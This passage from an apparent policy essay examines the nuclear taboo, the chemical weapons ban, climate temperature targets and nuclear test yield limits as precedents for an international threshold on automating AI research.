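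Support also varied with attitudes to punishment. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight opinions they associated with punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none.

Other experiments found stronger inhibitions. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews a study in which Carpenter and Montgomery repeated one of the American experiments with added questions about law and ethics. Carpenter and Montgomery found that norms against attacking civilians significantly affected people's answers. In a Russian survey by Smetana and Onderco, respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, so their objection can't have been only to civilian deaths. But an article in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India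 in which 37 to 54 per cent supported nuclear attacks even by foreign countries. None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons.

These results make it hard to believe that most Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable, but they are weaker evidence against a convention of non-use. Respondents say what they would prefer in an invented war, while a president has to deal with what Moscow, Beijing or Paris would do next. Restraint can last as long as leaders expect a damaging reaction, even if neither they nor their voters feel any revulsion. The worry about precedent in the 2013 experiment is the kind of reasoning that sustains a convention.

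Still, the surveys suggest that domestic opinion is a weak support for the line. Eisenhower and Dulles held back partly because they expected outrage at home as well as abroad, but a president who read these surveys while losing thousands of soldiers might expect approval at home.

### Ukraine and the condition of the norm

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage the United States and Europe from helping Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and no treaty obliges a nuclear-armed state to defend it. Yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons when it retreated in November 2022 from Kherson, a city it claimed to have annexed, or when Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Fear of a Western military response and the lack of good targets may explain this restraint as well as any norm against nuclear use does.

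A nuclear threat does not breach the convention of non-use, and in a way depends on that convention. Putin's warnings alarm people because nuclear weapons are regarded as exceptional. But if governments hear such threats often enough, they may come to expect nuclear use and plan for it, which would weaken the expectation of restraint.

The American attack on Iran in June 2025 also fits the pattern of restraint. The enrichment plant at Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Many survey respondents preferred a nuclear strike under similar conditions, but the United States used 14-tonne conventional bombs.

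Specialists nevertheless think the norm is under strain. In *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, Hoekema (2026) sees a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal" weapons. *House of Cards*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds broad support for non-use but also increasing disputes about it.

Goddard and Larkin are most concerned about accurate, low-yield weapons such as the B61-12. They cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with Minuteman warheads would kill three to four million people, while one with precision weapons might kill as few as 700. If people object to nuclear weapons mainly because they kill civilians, accurate, low-yield ones may seem acceptable. Governments could then start to distinguish between precise and imprecise weapons instead of nuclear and conventional ones. By Schelling's reasoning, that distinction would be a poor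 replacement because precision is a matter of degree.

### How good a precedent it is

The nuclear record shows that rivals can observe a limit for decades without a treaty requiring it, even where weapons on either side of it differ little in explosive power. An automation threshold would probably have fewer advantages.

The nuclear line is at zero, so nobody has to measure the amount of use, as they would have to measure automation under an 80 per cent limit. A nuclear explosion in war, unlike a change in how a laboratory works, would also be obvious to the whole world within hours, and each government would know that the others knew.

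Eight decades of non-use now support the nuclear line, but it began to constrain governments long before that record had built up. Dulles was already complaining about a taboo eight years after Hiroshima. Luck also played a part in those early years. Tannenwald suggests the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. Full automation of AI research might arrive too quickly for a similar record to build up.

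Above all, most nuclear weapons are far more destructive than any other weapon. People object to a 10-ton nuclear shell largely because they fear that using it would lead to the use of 300,000-ton warheads. Nuclear non-use is therefore a reasonable precedent for a conventional line drawn well short of a real danger, as in the worked example with a large loss at the last step. It gives much less support to a line on a scale where harm rises evenly.

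A state also loses nothing in peacetime by not using its nuclear weapons. An AI company that stopped at an automation threshold, however, would give up research progress every day, and its government would have to enforce the stop.

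## The ban on chemical weapons

The record of chemical weapons shows what happens to a convention after somebody breaks it, which the unbroken nuclear record can't show. In 1899 governments first promised not to use poison gas, and several have used it since.

### From The Hague to Geneva

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells existed yet, and Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in Belgium. Germany argued that this was legal because the agreement covered only projectiles. Before long both sides were firing gas shells, which plainly broke the agreement.

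Governments tried again at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A committee of experts advised that the only workable limit was a ban on gas attacks against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban instead. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Hughes's choice of "no gas" over "some gas" fits Schelling's theory, but the other delegates seem to have agreed mainly because the ban repeated earlier promises and left them free to prepare for gas warfare.

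The *Geneva Protocol* (1925) bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar substances. States could still make and store them, and nobody checked compliance. Many governments also reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, used gas first. NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, concludes that these reservations made the protocol a no-first-use agreement.

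The ban faced its own version of the arbitrariness objection. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would prevent American soldiers from blinding an enemy for an hour and force them to bayonet him or blow him up instead. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

### A definition by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further. Its members may never develop, produce, store or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and they must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with 193 member states, carries out inspections.

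The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes listed on the OPCW website include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The definition covers chemicals and devices that nobody has invented yet, which removes the kind of loophole that Germany used in 1915.

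The drawback is that the same substance can fall on either side of the line. Towns use chlorine to purify water, but a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon if a helicopter crew drops it on a village to poison people. Inspectors can remove a stock of sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, but they can't rid a country of chlorine.

Tear gas is a riot-control agent, which OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines as a chemical outside the treaty's lists of controlled substances that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that wear off soon after exposure ends. The police may fire it at a crowd, but an army may not use it "as a method of warfare". This can look perverse, since soldiers are allowed to shoot people they may not tear-gas. One justification is that troops under attack can't easily tell tear gas from a lethal gas, and may reply with a lethal one. Another is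 that tear gas can be used to drive soldiers out of cover so that they can be shot, as the United States did in Vietnam. The convention does not define "method of warfare", so there is room to argue over whether troops may use tear gas to control prisoners or police an occupied town.

A red line on intelligence recursion would also concern use rather than possession, so a rival would have the same problem of finding out what a company was doing with its models.

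### Restraint in the Second World War

Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it in battle. According to Price and Tannenwald, historians largely agree on three reasons: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and the armed forces were unprepared to use it.

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks that fear of retaliation does not adequately explain why the two sides refrained from using gas against each other. The same fear did not stop either side from bombing cities or sinking merchant ships. The United States also held back from using gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective and where, in Price and Tannenwald's view, there was no threat of retaliation in kind.

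Price argues that the ban is a historical construction, and that accidents contributed a good deal to it. The 1899 declaration outlawed a weapon that did not yet exist. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. Their campaign frightened people into demanding a ban, even though gas was easier to defend against than other new weapons. Each new agreement could then be presented as confirming the last. Price and Tannenwald call the Geneva Protocol the "focal point" of the norm.

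This account gives Schelling's theory a plausible history, but it does not explain why other interwar limits failed. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, both of which governments had also tried to restrict. He attributes the different results to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The German navy believed in submarine raiding and the British air force in bombing, and each broke the limits. Gas did not fit the plans of any major army. German commanders, for example, wanted a war of rapid movement, and contaminated ground would have slowed their own troops.

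The submarine rules are especially good evidence for Legro's case. A 1936 agreement required a submarine to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it, with narrow exceptions. This rule was at least as specific as the ban on gas, but Germany abandoned it early in the war, and the United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan shortly after Pearl Harbor.

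Price and Tannenwald reply that the armies' lack of preparation itself needs explaining, and that legal and moral opposition had helped keep gas from becoming a standard weapon. Both accounts may be right about gas. But Legro's comparison suggests that a conspicuous line is vulnerable when the organisations it restrains have built their plans around crossing it. In this respect, AI companies that expect to automate their research are more like the German navy than the German army.

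### How the ban compares with other laws of war

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) provides a broader comparison, using data on wars between states from 1900 to 1991. The data pair each country with each enemy it fought. The table shows how many of these pairs included at least one side that broke a given rule. The last column adds the two sides' compliance scores, so 2 means neither side committed any known violation and 8 means both committed massive violations.

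| Rule | Pairs with a violation | Share | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 23 of 102 | 23% | 2.49 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 21 of 34 | 62% | 3.29 |
| Aerial bombing | 60 of 80 | 75% | 3.39 |
| Conduct at sea | 38 of 50 | 76% | 3.56 |
| Prisoners of war | 79 of 85 | 93% | 4.64 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 57 of 59 | 97% | 4.24 |
| Cultural property | 32 of 33 | 97% | 4.18 |
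| Treatment of civilians | 88 of 90 | 98% | 5.09 |

The ban on chemical weapons has the best compliance record by a wide margin, though Morrow's methods exaggerate that margin. When specialist histories mention no chemical attack, Morrow counts the state as complying, even if it had no chemical weapons. When there is no evidence about how a state treated prisoners or civilians, Morrow assumes that its soldiers committed some violations. Morrow makes no such assumption about bombing or conduct at sea, yet states broke those rules in about three-quarters of the pairs.

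Morrow attributes the difference mainly to whether individual soldiers can break a rule on their own, rather than to the clarity of the line, which would have better supported Schelling's theory. Any armed soldier can shoot a prisoner, but soldiers can use gas only if commanders supply it. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy can't tell whether their government is trying to comply, and retaliation may spread. The order of the rules in the data roughly follows how much scope each leaves to individuals.

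Morrow's evidence on clarity is inconsistent. Morrow concludes that states react more strongly to clear violations than to legally doubtful ones, but one part of the analysis finds about equally strong reactions when both sides have ratified the treaty. That finding rests on only ten doubtful cases, too few to settle much. The analysis also measures whether a particular act was clearly illegal, not whether the rule was simple. The rule against killing prisoners is about as simple as the rule against gas but has a far worse record of compliance, so simplicity is evidently not enough. It may still help when a breach also requires a decision by national leaders, because the victim then learns something about the enemy's government from any confirmed gas attack.

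An automation threshold could resemble either the rules on prisoners or the ban on gas, depending on what it measures. A limit on the percentage of work automated is more like the rules on prisoners, because thousands of engineers can each hand a little more work to AI systems without any government deciding that they should. Assigning a large part of a datacentre to autonomous AI researchers is closer to issuing gas shells, because managers have to decide to do it.

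The ban seldom collapsed completely, but the results were very bad when it did. In 14 of the 23 pairs with chemical or biological violations, only one side broke the ban, often because the victim could not reply in kind. In the other nine, both sides did, and the average score was 5.89, worse than for any other rule that both sides broke.

### The Syrian red line

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama was asked about the Syrian government's chemical weapons. He said the red line would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would change his calculus. The international rule allowed no use at all, but Obama's wording suggested that the quantity mattered. He also didn't specify how the United States would respond.

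In June 2013 the White House concluded that Bashar al-Assad's government had used sarin on a small scale several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more support to the Syrian opposition. Two months later, on 21 August, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus. The United States put the death toll at 1,429, while other estimates were lower.

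Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against joining them, and he then asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. He now said, "I didn't set a red line, the world set a red line." Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, finds a lot of truth in this, since the attack had moved the United States towards action when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not, but adds that the remark plays down Obama's own contribution. The long-standing convention had made Ghouta an obvious breach but had not committed any particular country to respond.

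In September 2013 Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention, and by the following summer about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. Air strikes could hardly have destroyed as much, though the threat of them probably helped produce the agreement. But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2014 reports began that its forces were attacking with chlorine, which required no military stockpile, and for three years no Western government responded to these attacks with force.

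On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later. A chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people on 7 April 2018, and the United States, Britain and France then struck three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

These responses suggest that the limit in practice depended partly on the number of deaths. Syrian commanders could reasonably have learned that they might use small amounts of chlorine but should avoid killing dozens of people at once. The strikes may have reinforced that lesson, since reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after 2018. But by then Assad had retaken most of the country's large cities and had less need for chemical weapons.

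The diplomatic response was slower. In 2020 the OPCW's executive council approved a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* says this opened the way for members to hold a fellow member accountable for major breaches for the first time. The members suspended Syria's voting rights the next year. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have helped inspectors find what he concealed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026.

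### Tear gas in Ukraine

In Ukraine, most of the evidence concerns riot-control agents. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions that contained these agents or other toxic chemicals, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Western intelligence agencies believe Russian forces use tear gas to force soldiers out of trenches and then fire on them. The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies made the same accusation in July 2025.

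In the most thoroughly documented incident, Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a gas grenade into a trench in September 2024. Laboratories working for the OPCW found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the scene, but this does not show who used it. Ukrainian investigators blamed Russian troops in a 79-page report in November 2026. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy dismissed the findings as based on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

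Officials from 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, but did not threaten force. The United States and its allies had struck Syria, but Syria was much weaker than Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Each use of tear gas is also minor compared with the rest of the war. Support for enforcing the ban has weakened in other ways too. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

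### What the breaches did to the norm

Schelling expected that using nuclear weapons once in a limited war would largely destroy the feeling that they were different. The history of chemical weapons supports a limited version of this prediction, in which use continues within the same war once it has begun. After Ypres, gas became routine on the Western Front. Iraq used it against Iran from 1983 until the war ended in 1988, and Syrian forces kept using chlorine for years.

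The prediction is much less accurate from one war to the next. The Geneva Protocol followed the gas attacks of the First World War. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, which led some people to expect its use everywhere in the next European war, but the European powers refrained. Governments completed the 1993 convention a few years after the Iran–Iraq War, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

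Price thinks that some violations strengthened the ban. Both sides in Syria denied using chemical weapons, and Price (2013) argues that this confirmed that no government could admit to using them and expect acceptance. Iraq endorsed the general rule even as it claimed a right to defend its territory with gas. Both responses maintained the common knowledge that gas was forbidden. By contrast, Germany defended its 1915 chlorine attack by arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces, which challenged the reason for having a rule at all.

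But denial is easy for a government. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that many commentators considered the norm intact even though the threatened strikes after Ghouta did not happen, the Security Council could not agree on a process for assigning blame, and prosecutions seemed unlikely. If neither repeated attacks nor the lack of punishment counts against the norm, it is hard to say what would. A better measure is the number of countries that still use or openly keep chemical weapons. The norm has survived by that measure, although it has protected Syrians and Ukrainians rather poorly.

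The ban may have survived partly because governments did not treat every breach as a precedent for themselves. Italy justified its attacks by claiming that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation, and Price and Tannenwald argue that Europeans already judged colonial wars by different standards. Europeans could therefore still expect restraint from one another after Italy's attacks. If this explanation is right, two rivals might keep observing a limit after a third state broke it, provided that neither took that state's behaviour as a guide to the other's.

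States also had time to restore the ban after the First World War. Using gas in one war did not prevent commanders from refraining in the next, and in Europe they had two decades to reconsider. The gains from crossing an automation threshold would be much harder to reverse, so rivals might have no chance to restore the limit.

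## Temperature targets and other negotiated numbers

Unlike the norms against using nuclear and chemical weapons, a threshold of 80 per cent automation would be a number partway along a scale. The best-known international limits of that kind are the targets of keeping global warming below 2°C or 1.5°C. Governments agreed on these numbers but have never promised large enough emissions cuts to meet them. A less famous limit, of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests, did restrain two rivals.

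### How two degrees became the target

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2°C target to the economist William Nordhaus. In papers from 1975 and 1977, Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He gave no data for this and called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory". In 2010 he told Carlo Jaeger that he had forgotten making the suggestion.

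An international advisory group revived the 2°C figure in 1990 as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change calculated it differently. The council took 16.1°C as the highest global average of roughly the last 800,000 years and added half a degree of tolerance, which gave a maximum of 16.6°C. The average at the time was about 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3°C of further warming. Adding the 0.7°C of warming since before industrialisation gave 2°C. A tolerance of 0.3 or 0.8 degrees would have been about as easy to defend and would have produced a limit of 1.8 or 2.3°C.

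The European Union adopted a 2°C limit on warming in 1996. At the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, a group of governments drew up an accord that recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, but the full conference only took note of it. The next year's conference in Cancún put the number into a formal decision. The political scientist David Victor points out, in The New York Times' *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), that the number appears in a paragraph beginning "further recognizes", before the text on what the parties agree to do. *2°C* (2011), a working paper from the French institute IDDRI, describes the number as the most readable formulation available to the negotiators, but also the vaguest and the least directly binding.

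By 2015 more than a hundred countries supported a limit of 1.5°C. The parties to that year's Paris Agreement aim to hold warming to "well below" 2°C and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

### The focal-point defence

Jaeger and Jaeger distinguish three ways to justify 2°C. One treats it as the threshold for a catastrophe, but different catastrophes suggest different thresholds. Simulations suggested that an important system of Atlantic currents would survive warming of up to 2.5°C, while evidence on sea levels pointed to a limit well below 2°C. Another justification weighs the costs of cutting emissions against the benefits. Nordhaus's later calculations put the best outcome at about 3.5°C, but Jaeger and Jaeger could draw curves that made 2°C look reasonable and were consistent with the economist Nicholas Stern's more alarming figures.

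Jaeger and Jaeger prefer a third justification for the 2°C target, that it is a focal point for the many governments, cities and companies that need to act. They compare it to the speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour in many European cities. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and 100 would be too dangerous, but within the sensible range people choose 50 rather than 47 or 53 because it stands out. Two degrees stands out in the same way, and temperature means more to most people than parts per million of a gas. Jaeger and Jaeger accept that 3°C, or 2° Fahrenheit, might have worked as well. They also think the world may well exceed 2°C for a time, but they don't count this as an argument against the target, just as speeding isn't an argument against a speed limit.

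This explains quite well why governments settled on a number that neither science nor economics had singled out, but it explains less well what happened next. Jaeger and Jaeger thought 2°C was a much better focal point than 1.5°C, and Schelling's remarks on round numbers would suggest the same, yet within five years a treaty included both. A large group of countries with a strong reason to want a lower limit had made 1.5°C prominent.

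The speed limit comparison is a bigger difficulty, because a speed limit tells each driver what to do, and Jaeger and Jaeger concede that a temperature target gives countries no such instruction. Unlike the players in Schelling's puzzles, governments also have a reason not to match each other. A government that expects others to cut their emissions can benefit from the cooler climate while it keeps burning coal. Jaeger and Jaeger reply that some countries can cut emissions successfully even if their competitors do not, and that others would then follow. If they are right, the target may help to coordinate the cuts, but the motive for them is economic gain.

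### What the critics said

In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2015), Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues write that no scientific assessment ever defended 2°C as a safe level. They accept that it is a useful focal point and that temperature is the best quantity to limit, but they find little evidence of a single threshold for the whole planet, and say that if there is one, nobody knows where. Even without such a threshold, harm can grow faster than temperature. The number of very hot days rises about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C, without a sudden jump at 2°C.

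They also note two gaps in the definition. "Pre-industrial" could mean 1750 or the late nineteenth century, and the choice affects how much past pollution each country has to answer for. It was also unclear whether the world could exceed the target temporarily and then come back below it.

Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel had attacked the target in *Nature* the year before. Dickinson College's *Ditch the 2°C limit?* summarises their two political objections: staying below 2°C is feasible only under heroic assumptions about cooperation and technology, and the target does not translate into a specific amount of emissions for any particular government. In *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'* (2014), a university press release, Kennel said that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to".

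Victor and Kennel wanted several indicators, including some that governments and firms could control more directly. Victor cited experience with the United Nations' development goals to argue that a useful indicator has to respond to human action within a few years. His opponents replied that more indicators would give people more to argue about. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer added that the concentration of carbon dioxide is only loosely related to the harm people want to avoid.

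Both sides have a point, and the dilemma is general. A measure close to the harm, such as temperature, is hard to turn into instructions, but a measure close to what people do may miss the harm. Knutti and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Total carbon dioxide emissions determine most of the warming, so any temperature limit requires emissions to eventually fall to about zero. Unlike a 2°C limit, a net-zero goal can apply to each country separately.

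### A threshold in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate better when they know where a disaster begins. They had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a large sum.

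In some groups the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised wheel chose it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the players knew the exact loss. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

| Threshold | Loss for each player | Average proposal | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
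|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than players who did, but contributed about half as much. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

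The incentives explain the result. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth player can supply the missing 15 with 10 cheap chips and 5 expensive ones, for €6. Contributing nothing would save the €6 but cause the €15 loss, so the player contributes. About half the players facing a known threshold gave exactly 15, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the obvious focal point.

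Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Once the group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also returns €0.05 to each, for a total of €0.20. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 but brings the ten players €2 together, so the group would like everyone to buy expensive chips, but no individual wants to.

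With a known threshold, each player's last chip determines whether everyone suffers. Barrett remarks in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that nature itself then enforces the agreement. An agreed number is not enforced in this way. If the group had picked 150 as its target without knowing the real threshold, a player who brought the total down to 149 would have raised the risk by one percentage point and saved €1.

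Even with some uncertainty, the last expensive chip is worth buying if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, because by the same arithmetic the reduction in risk is then worth at least €0.95. In a further experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation depends sharply on whether the uncertainty is above or below such a dividing line. A fairly precise estimate of where a recursion begins might therefore be enough for states trying to stop short of it, but a rough one would be of limited use.

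### Whether setting a target changes what people do

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, added an official group target. The 195 participants played in groups of five, and each had 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. The threshold lay between 50 and 100 chips, and crossing it cost each player €20. Each group's target was the median of its players' proposals. Players then made pledges and contributed in two rounds. To imitate the reviews in the Paris Agreement, players in most groups also graded one another's behaviour on the scale used in German schools. The grades did not affect payments.

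Under every version of the rules, players on average pledged less than the average target and contributed less than they pledged. When they knew they would be graded, either before contributing or at the very end, they proposed targets about 13 chips higher, but contributions rose much less. The best result came with grading at the end, where contributions were 19 per cent higher than without grading, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The average chance of disaster was 62 per cent in those groups, compared with 84 per cent in groups without grades.

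Groups that set the maximum target of 100 contributed more, at 70 chips on average compared with 59 in the others. But the groups chose their own targets, so keener groups may have chosen higher ones. In the study's regression, the target had no significant direct effect on contributions. Players' expectations of the others mattered more. Players gave about three-quarters of a chip more for each extra chip they expected the others to give on average.

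Schelling argued that a limit gets its authority from people's expectations, and this result fits his view. It also shows that setting a target may do little to create those expectations. The most successful groups had set an average target of 94, only slightly higher than the 85 set by the least successful, but their members gave more than twice as much in the first round. Early contributions seem to have persuaded people when targets and pledges did not.

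These were one-off games among students with a few euros at stake, whereas governments meet every year. Still, climate policy has followed a similar pattern of high targets, lower pledges and still lower contributions.

### The 1.5°C target in 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that warming of more than 1.5°C is "imminent and unavoidable". Even in its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century before falling. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that this scenario would require emissions in 2035 to be 45 per cent below their 2025 level, while current pledges would reduce them by 11 to 15 per cent even if kept in full. Under existing policies, warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100. In November the annual UN climate conference in Antalya ended without its planned overall pact because governments disagreed about fossil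 fuels, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

It is not obvious when the world crosses the 1.5°C line, because the target concerns averages over decades and a single hot year does not count as a breach. The year 2024 was already more than 1.5°C above the level of 1850–1900. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the average for January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C above that level. The European Union's Copernicus service gave a chance of more than 99 per cent that the whole year would exceed 1.5°C, as Pan (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

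UN bodies also describe the 1.5°C goal differently. The headline of UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a page from the UN's information office for Western Europe, calls it "no longer viable". UNEP calls its new scenario, in which the temperature returns to 1.5°C by 2100, "still aligned" with the Paris Agreement, and now measures countries' pledges against it. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, puts the shortfall for 2035 at 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. It would have been 25 billion against the scenario in the previous year's report. So the 1.5°C figure has survived, but as a level to return to rather than a ceiling. The 38th parallel in Korea also became a line to return to, but there each army could see whether the other had gone back.

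The targets may still have done some good. Emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and the targets gave governments a reason to adopt such policies. But solar and wind power also spread faster than forecast, so the Paris Agreement can't explain all of the slowdown.

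### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An explosion of 160 kilotons does not differ in kind from one of 140, so by Schelling's standards this was a poor place to draw a line. Its one advantage over the limits he had in mind was that the two governments negotiated it openly and wrote it down.

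The limit was due to take effect on 31 March 1976, and the United States hurried to finish its larger tests. Two weeks before the date, it set off an explosion of more than 500 kilotons in Nevada. In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit, although the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. They also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly.

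The main trouble was measurement. Each side estimated the other's yields from distant earthquake sensors, and the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some rocks than in others. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, seismologists later put the magnitude *m* at roughly

*m* = 4.05 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* in Nevada, and

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would therefore register at about magnitude 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would calculate a yield of more than 500 kilotons. American analysts corrected for the difference in geology, but for years their correction was too small.

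In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. That year each country also let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. A protocol agreed in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's tests on site if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December.

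The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested weapons of several megatons in the early 1970s. There is no good evidence that either went significantly above 150 kilotons after March 1976. The limit held for fourteen years without ratification, through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and years of American accusations. It also survived tests by China, which was outside the agreement and set off an explosion of several hundred kilotons in 1992.

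The 150-kiloton limit was not very demanding, though. Both sides kept the large warheads they had already tested, and designers could often learn what they needed by testing a large weapon at reduced yield. Critics complained at the time that the limit was too high to slow the arms race.

### Zero yield

When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, several nuclear powers wanted to exempt very small explosions. The limits they considered ranged from the equivalent of about two kilograms of TNT to hundreds of tons, depending on what each country's weapon laboratories wanted. The other countries had little reason to prefer any of these figures. In August 1995 France and the United States backed zero, and the others eventually followed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any nuclear explosion and contains no figure for yield.

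This outcome could have been predicted from Schelling's argument about gas and small nuclear weapons, because "none" was the only limit that did not favour a particular laboratory's programme. But a limit of zero is harder to monitor than one of 150 kilotons. Sensors around the world would pick up a large test at once, while a country might hide an explosion equivalent to a few kilograms or even tons of TNT. Since 2019 the United States has accused Russia of experiments that produced some nuclear yield, which Russia denies. The treaty also leaves "nuclear explosion" undefined, so governments have had to work out which laboratory experiments a zero limit allows.

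The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025. Doubts about tiny explosions do have consequences, however. In October 2025 President Trump said other countries were testing and ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with them.

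### Why one arbitrary number restrained states

The numbers differ in what happens when somebody exceeds them.

| | 1.5°C or 2°C | 150 kilotons | Zero yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who crosses the line | All emitting countries together | One state | One state |
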